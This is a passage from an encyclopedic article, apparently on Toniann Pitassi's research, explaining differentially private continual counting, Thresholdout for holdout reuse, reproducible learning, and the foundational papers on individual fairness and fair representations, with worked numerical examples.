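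Dwork and colleagues credit Mironov, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith with suggesting an approach very close to this one after seeing an earlier, less accurate algorithm. The published version arranges the noise differently to also protect people if someone seizes the computer's memory. It keeps one running count that starts from a random value, and adds the noise of every block shorter than T that contains the current step, so with eight steps each output contains four noise terms. Suppose an event occurs at step 8 and an intruder then reads the memory. Removing the event and raising the starting value by 1 leaves the stored count unchanged, and lowering the noise of blocks 1–4, 5–6 and 7 by 1 each keeps all seven earlier outputs the same. These four changes alter the probability of what the intruder sees by a factor of at most e^ε, so the intruder learns little about whether the event happened.

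The error can be larger at some steps than at a typical one. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the error stays within a constant times (log T)^2.5/ε at all T steps simultaneously, and later researchers tightened the analysis to give (log T)²/ε. Dwork and colleagues also proved a lower bound proportional to log T in the 2010 paper.

The proof of the lower bound divides the stream into T/k intervals of k steps and considers streams in which one interval is full of events and the others are empty. If the error is always below k/2, the estimate first rises past k/2 in the full interval. Each of these streams differs from the empty stream in k events, so differential privacy requires that, on the empty stream, the estimate first rise past k/2 in any given interval with probability at least about e^(−εk). These T/k probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so k must be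 at least about (log T)/ε, and the error must be of that order too.

The gap between log T and (log T)² remained open until 2026. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proved that the worst error over all steps must be at least proportional to (log T)²/ε under pure privacy, which matches the block method. Harrison and Leeman proved the same bound at about the same time, building on an earlier version of that paper, and extended it to approximate privacy with δ of at most 1/T, the range practitioners normally recommend. They also showed that the typical error of (log T)^1.5/ε at a single step is optimal. Both results hold even if the algorithm sees the whole stream in advance, so the difficulty comes from publishing all the totals, not from publishing them in real time.

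Private counting is now part of other algorithms, including methods for training a shared machine learning model on data that stays on users' devices.

### Reusing a test set

Differential privacy also helps analysts avoid overfitting when they reuse data, even if confidentiality isn't a concern. Analysts often build a model on a training set and measure its accuracy on a separate holdout set. The measurement is reliable if they use the holdout once. In practice, they look at the result, adjust the model and test it again, and the model gradually adapts to chance features of the holdout.

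Vitaly Feldman, then at IBM, told IBM Research (2015) that a chance conversation with Aaron Roth at a workshop led to a joint project on this problem. The other members were Dwork, Moritz Hardt, Pitassi and Omer Reingold. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), the six showed that differential privacy can keep answers accurate even when each question depends on earlier answers. They turned the idea into a practical tool in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015).

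Their experiment shows how quickly the problem arises. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label of +1 or −1, and split them equally into a training set and a holdout set. The labels had no connection with the attributes, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. The simulated analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign on both sets and a size of at least 0.01 on each. The classifier then predicted the label by a vote of up to 500 of these attributes, each counted in the direction of its correlation.

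With 500 attributes, the classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on both sets, but its accuracy on fresh data was about 50%. By a rough calculation, chance correlations account for the 63%. A correlation of 0.01 is one standard deviation here, so about 32% of useless attributes have a correlation at least that strong on each set. Of those that do so on both sets, half have the same sign on each, which leaves about 500 of the 10,000. Their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 0.015. Together they shift the vote toward the correct label by about 7.6, compared with a random spread of about 22, enough to classify 63% of the holdout points correctly.

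The remedy, Thresholdout, gives the analyst full access to the training set but keeps the holdout hidden. The analyst submits a function that assigns each data point a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Thresholdout compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with a little noise added, it returns the training average. Otherwise it returns the holdout average with noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

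An analyst whose results hold up learns almost nothing about the holdout, and one who overfits the training set gets a corrected estimate. The answers are differentially private, and so is anything the analyst does with them. No single holdout point can much affect which function the analyst tries next, so that function should score about as well on the holdout as on new data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues make this precise in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*. If an ε-differentially private procedure chooses the function, its average on n data points differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 6e^(−ε²n). For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that probability is less than one in ten billion.

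The number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, n, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than n². The restriction matters because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can answer many more than n² arbitrary questions that depend on earlier answers.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the false accuracy disappeared. In another test, they gave 20 of the attributes a weak but real connection to the label, so that a classifier combining all 20 could reach about 61% accuracy. Thresholdout still allowed the analyst to find a good classifier. These were small demonstrations on artificial data, and they did not test the theorem directly, because the researchers used less conservative settings than the proof requires and a different kind of noise for which the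 guarantee does not hold. They called for more work on real applications.

### Reproducible learning

Even a valid result may change when another team repeats the analysis on new data. In *Reproducibility in Learning* (2022), Impagliazzo, Rex Lei, Pitassi and Jessica Sorrell asked when a learning algorithm can return exactly the same output on a new sample. The National Academy of Sciences describes the paper's framework as the most recent part of Pitassi's work on machine learning.

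Let A be an algorithm that takes a sample S and a string r of random bits. A is ρ-reproducible if, for every distribution of the data,

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S and S′ are independent samples from that distribution and both runs use the same r. The number ρ is the largest acceptable probability that the two outputs differ.

The shared random bits are essential. Suppose two polls estimate the share of voters who support a proposal, and each team rounds its result to the nearest 10%. If the polls find 44.8% and 45.2%, the teams report 40% and 50%. Any other fixed rounding rule would also separate some nearly equal results, because its answer has to change somewhere as the true share rises from 0 to 100%.

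The teams can avoid this by shifting all the rounding boundaries by the same random amount. The boundaries are 10 percentage points apart and the estimates differ by 0.4 points, so the chance that a boundary falls between the estimates is only 4%. If each team chose its own shift, they would almost never report the same number. A researcher who wants others to reproduce a result must therefore publish the random bits along with the method.

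Reproducibility requires more data than accuracy alone. When support is near one half, two polls of about 20,000 people differ by 0.4 points on average. Cutting the chance of disagreement from 4% to 0.4% requires polls 100 times as large, because the difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Impagliazzo and colleagues used random rounding to make any algorithm that relies on estimated averages reproducible, and found a reproducible way to learn linear classifiers.

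The same four researchers wrote *Stability is Stable* (2023) with Mark Bun and three others. The paper renames reproducibility "replicability" and shows, for a broad class of statistical problems, how to convert a replicable algorithm into a differentially private one and vice versa, using at most polynomially more data.

It is easy to turn a reproducible algorithm into a differentially private one. The new algorithm divides the data into many groups and runs the reproducible algorithm on each with the same random bits, so most groups produce the same output. One person's data can change the result of only one group, so a noisy vote among the groups selects the common output while protecting everyone's privacy.

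Converting a differentially private algorithm into a reproducible one can take far more computing time. If public-key cryptography is secure, some problems have fast differentially private algorithms but no fast reproducible ones.

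## Two founding papers on algorithmic fairness

Cynthia Dwork became interested in fairness in 2011, after her work on differential privacy. She said in a 2016 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Force Our Machines to Play Fair*, that she had wanted a new problem for variety, and "one that would have some social implications". She expected algorithms to influence which advertisements people saw, which loans they could get and which colleges admitted them.

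Dwork wrote her first paper on the subject, *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), with Moritz Hardt, Pitassi, Omer Reingold and Richard Zemel. It appeared in conference proceedings in 2012. They thank the computer scientist Amos Fiat for a long discussion that started the project. Pitassi did part of the work while visiting Microsoft Research, as she had with her privacy papers.

The main example in "Fairness Through Awareness" came from a 2010 newspaper report. A tracking company sorted website visitors into 66 groups by browsing, shopping and location, and Capital One used the groups to decide which credit cards to show them. Such a system could illegally steer members of a minority toward worse offers even if nobody had entered their race.

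### Why ignoring group membership fails

Deleting race, sex or any other protected attribute from the data often achieves little because other data reveal the same thing. Dwork and colleagues cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male Facebook friends, so deleting his own answer would not have hidden it. Redlining, the practice of denying financial services to certain neighborhoods because of who lives there, similarly uses addresses as a proxy for protected attributes.

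Ignoring group membership can also cause mistakes. Suppose the most talented students in a minority study science and the less talented study finance, while the reverse is true in the majority. An employer who looks for talent among finance graduates will choose the most talented members of the majority but the less talented members of the minority. To avoid this, the employer has to know which group an applicant belongs to. Dwork told Quanta Magazine that this example gave the paper its title.

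### How equal rates can hide unfairness

Another remedy is statistical parity, or group fairness, which requires that two groups receive positive decisions at the same rate. An advantage is that a person's outcome then gives no information about which group they belong to.

But equal rates still allow plainly unfair treatment of individuals. The employer above could hire 5% of each group and still pass over the minority's best candidates. A firm could interview equal shares of both groups but deliberately choose unqualified minority candidates, then cite their poor results to justify rejecting the minority in future. An advertiser could show a product to likely buyers in one group and to an equal share of uninterested people in the other. Almost everyone who clicked would then belong to the first group.

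### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork and colleagues proposed individual fairness instead, the requirement that people who are similar for a given task receive similar treatment. Their definition starts from a similarity metric, a function d(x, y) that gives the distance, from 0 to 1, between any two people x and y for that task. A classifier M assigns each person a probability for each possible outcome. It is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

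D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. For a yes-or-no decision, D is simply the difference between the two chances of acceptance. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and the classifier accepts one with probability 0.7, it must accept the other with probability at least 0.6 and at most 0.8.

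The definition needs probabilities because a classifier that always gave a definite answer would have to treat any two people identically if the distance between them was less than 1. A chain of applicants, each slightly different from the last, would then all get the same answer.

Treating everyone alike always satisfies the condition, so choosing a useful classifier requires a second criterion. The vendor, such as the credit card company, assigns a loss to each possible outcome for each person. A linear program then finds the outcome probabilities that minimize the average loss while satisfying the condition for every pair of people. A trusted party that holds the data can do this calculation and give the vendor only the outcomes. The vendor cannot break the guarantee using the outcomes alone.

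Differential privacy is a special case of this condition in which data sets take the place of people. If the distance between two data sets is ε times the number of records in which they differ, and D is the largest logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the same outcome, the condition is exactly ε-differential privacy. Dwork and colleagues also borrowed a privacy technique that replaces each person x with a random person y, chosen with probability proportional to e^(−d(x, y)). This is much faster than the linear program, and y is close to x on average if people differ in only a few independent ways.

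### When individual fairness gives equal rates

Individual fairness leads to statistical parity only if the earthmover distance between the two groups is small. This distance is the least total movement, measured by the metric, needed to make one group's distribution match the other's.

Suppose all applicants are either strong or weak, the two types are 0.5 apart, and applicants of the same type are identical for the task. In group A 90% are weak, and in group B 30% are. To make A match B, 60% of A's members must move a distance of 0.5, so the earthmover distance is 0.3. An individually fair classifier can give strong applicants at most a 0.5 higher probability of acceptance than weak ones, so the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest gap an individually fair classifier can produce between two groups always equals the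 earthmover distance between them.

When the groups are far apart, individual fairness may protect people too little. Suppose a protected group is 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, as do an equal number of people outside the group. If the metric places low and high scores far apart, a lender is allowed to show people with low scores a less attractive loan. But a hostile lender could instead show them a message designed to drive them away, and would lose 90% of the protected group and only 10% of everyone else.

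For such cases the paper proposes "fair affirmative action", which requires equal rates across the two groups and keeps individual fairness within each group. The method matches each member of the protected group with members of the other group, making the matches as close as possible while covering the other group evenly. Each person then receives the average of their matches' treatment. Dwork compared the approach to the Texas rule that guarantees the top students from each high school a place at a state university.

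### Who chooses the metric?

The main objection to individual fairness is that nobody knows how to choose the similarity metric. Dwork and colleagues wrote that justifying the assumption that a metric is available was one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. In *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), Dwork and Ilvento called the need for a metric the main practical barrier to adoption. Dwork told Quanta that she thought the problem was much harder than privacy and doubted that people could agree on who should count as similar. A college, for example, would have to compare very different applicants who might be equally desirable, and the same two people may be alike for one purpose but not for another.

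She replies that the metric should be public, and that people should have the right to argue about it and influence how it changes. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012) suggests that a regulator might impose a metric or a civil rights organization might propose one. It also points out that lenders and colleges already use metrics, such as credit scores, often without disclosing them. This is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not explain how to settle the disagreements that disclosure would reveal. An existing score may also reflect past discrimination, as Kim, Reingold and Rothblum warned in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018).

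Kim and colleagues developed a method that needs much less information, because experts judge the similarity of only a small random sample of pairs. It guarantees that, for each of a large collection of comparisons between subgroups, the average difference in treatment is at most slightly more than the average distance. The number of judgments grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. However, the guarantee applies to averages, not to every pair, and the experts' judgments must still reflect a single underlying metric.

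Even with an agreed metric, fair classifiers can be unfair in combination. Suppose two people are equally qualified for a job, and a job advertiser bids to reach each with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids for one of them with probability 0.5 and for the other with probability 0.1, and outbids the job advertiser whenever both bid. The first person sees the job advertisement with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the second with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each advertiser may be fair by the metric for its own task, but the job advertisement is still shown unfairly. Dwork and Ilvento proved that such failures are possible for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, whatever rule breaks ties between the advertisers. One solution is to choose an advertiser at random and then run only that advertiser's classifier.

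### Learning a fair representation

In *Learning Fair Representations* (2013), Zemel, Wu and colleagues, including Pitassi and Dwork, tried to reduce the dependence on a given metric. They also wanted a method that could handle new people, since the linear program covered only a fixed set. They proposed a fair representation, a re-encoding of data that keeps useful information while hiding membership of a protected group. An impartial party would produce this representation, and vendors could then train any classifier on it.

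Their representation consists of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the data, like imaginary typical people. The method assigns each real person to a prototype at random, with probability proportional to e^(−distance). If there are only two prototypes, at distances 1 and 2 from a person, that person goes to the first with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27.

Training adjusts the prototypes to minimize a weighted sum of three terms:

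L = A_z·L_z + A_x·L_x + A_y·L_y.

L_z measures unfairness by adding up, across all prototypes, the absolute difference between the two groups' average probabilities of assignment to each prototype. L_x measures lost information by rebuilding each person's data as a weighted average of the prototypes and comparing the result with the original. L_y measures prediction errors. Each prototype has a number between 0 and 1, and the prediction for a person is the average of these numbers, weighted by that person's assignment probabilities. The A's set the balance between the three terms.

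If L_z is zero, both groups have the same average probabilities and therefore the same average prediction. Training also sets how much each attribute counts toward distance, separately for each group, so a science degree could count more in one group than in another. This only partly answers the objection about the metric, because the learned distance helps to compress the data and predict recorded outcomes but does not establish who ought to receive similar treatment.

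Zemel and colleagues tested the method on three datasets.

| Dataset | People | Prediction | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 1,000 | Good or bad credit | Age |
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | Gender |
| Health | 147,473 | Any days in hospital within a year | Age over 65 |

They compared it with ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods. Overall, it reduced the gap between the groups' average predictions to very low levels while keeping accuracy fairly high. It also gave more consistent predictions for people with similar data. They used this consistency as their test of individual fairness, but they measured similarity by the raw data rather than by a metric that anyone had agreed was fair.

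On the Adult dataset, the average probability of being assigned to any given prototype differed by at most 0.0027 between men and women. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the representation retained essentially no information about gender. This gap does not measure differences in the final decisions.

They also tested whether a representation learned for one prediction task could be used for another. They removed age from the Adult data, learned a representation that hid gender but could still be used to predict income, and then used it to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than with a predictor trained on the original data, and discrimination was more than 97% lower.

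### What a stronger predictor could find

These results do not show that gender was unrecoverable. Suppose every woman has a 50% chance of being assigned to each of two prototypes. Half the men have chances of 90% and 10%, and the other half have 10% and 90%. The averages for women and men are equal, so the parity gap is zero. A vendor who sees only each person's randomly assigned prototype learns nothing about gender, but one who sees the probabilities can tell every woman from every man.

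In the transfer test, the new predictor did receive the probabilities, but it was linear, and a linear predictor gives both groups the same average prediction whenever their average probabilities are equal. The method's design therefore largely guarantees the drop in discrimination, and the small loss of accuracy is the more informative result. Zemel and colleagues also used a linear predictor to try to predict group membership from the representation. Its accuracy fell well toward the level of guessing, but they acknowledged that this result was specific to their way of predicting membership.

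Pitassi and Zemel later worked with Madras and Creager on *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), which uses one neural network to encode the data and another, the adversary, to guess each person's group from the encoding. The encoder learns to make the group hard to guess.

The adversary's success limits how unfair any later classifier can be. Its score is the share of group A it identifies correctly plus the share of group B it identifies correctly, minus 1, so random guessing scores 0. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of A and 40% of B. An adversary that guesses A for everyone accepted and B for everyone rejected would score 0.6 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which equals the gap in acceptance rates. If the best possible adversary scores only 0.05, no classifier that uses the encoding can have a gap above 0.05. In practice, the trained adversary may not be the best possible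 one.

Madras and colleagues tested the encoding on health data, with age over 70 as the protected attribute. They trained ordinary classifiers on it for ten new tasks, each predicting insurance claims for a particular medical condition. Of the five methods they compared, theirs had the smallest differences in error rates between the age groups on seven of the ten tasks. The method removed much of the recoverable information about age, but not all of it. A separate network could still predict the age group from the encoding with 76.1% accuracy, compared with 78.7% without any fairness requirement and about 74% from always guessing the larger group.

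A representation that hides one attribute may not protect people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women over 60. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method that stores information about each protected attribute in a separate part of the encoding. A user can then delete any combination of these parts without retraining the encoder.

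### Human decisions and causes

Pitassi's other papers with Zemel and his student David Madras dealt with the decision process around a prediction. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) studied models that can pass a case to a human. A model that does this based only on its own uncertainty will hand over difficult cases even if the human is worse at them, so the paper's model also learns which cases the human handles reliably.

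They simulated the human with another neural network. In one experiment on data about criminal defendants, they made the simulated human unreliable by reversing its decisions about younger people 30% of the time. The model learned to pass fewer of these cases and more of the others to the simulated human, and the best combinations were more accurate than either alone. Real judges and doctors may err in less regular ways. Madras said in the University of Toronto's *Predict responsibly* that the model had not yet been applied to any specific use.

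The causal modelling that the EATCS award committee praised starts from the fact that past decisions shape the data. Police record more drug arrests where they patrol more, so an algorithm that learns from arrests will send them back to the same neighborhoods. *Fairness through Causal Awareness* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) presents a model in which the protected attribute can influence both the past decision, such as whether to send police, and its result, such as the number of arrests. The model estimates these influences separately from the effect of the decision itself. In experiments it estimated the effects better than models that treated the protected attribute like any other data. It relies on the strong assumption that the recorded data contain enough information to infer hidden causes such as social and economic status.

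### Were these papers "founding"?

Work on fair classification predates both papers. In *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), Hutchinson and Mitchell traced quantitative definitions of fairness in educational testing and hiring back more than half a century, and found that some were identical to current ones in machine learning. In *Discrimination-aware data mining* (2008), Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini showed that removing discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination, and gave a precise formulation of redlining. They tested their approach on the German credit data that Zemel and colleagues used five years later.

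Dwork, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, and Ilvento credit it with starting the "rigorous theoretical study" of fairness in classification, though they name Pedreschi's paper and two others as predecessors in a footnote. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave the 2013 paper its Test of Time Award in 2023. ICML wrote in *Test-of-Time Award* (2023) that the paper "played an influential role in creating what is now a well established subfield" and introduced more of the machine learning community to group and individual fairness, which is a claim about the paper's influence rather than about whether it came first. It is accurate to call the two papers founding work on the formal theory of individual fairness and on fair representations, but not on discrimination by algorithms in general.

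### Pitassi's public views

Pitassi has said little in public about why she works on fairness, although Columbia Engineering's *Ask Us Anything* lists fairness and privacy in machine learning among her main interests. In a 2021 profile for the Vector Institute, Gormely wrote that a technical solution to problems such as the distribution of wealth is preferable to "political wins", but only those last two words are in quotation marks, so the preference is in Gormely's wording. Gormely also reported her view that a technical solution is as difficult to find as one based on public policy, and quoted her as saying, "It's even hard to formulate the question in a way that's precise." The profile contains no statement from her on AI safety or regulation.
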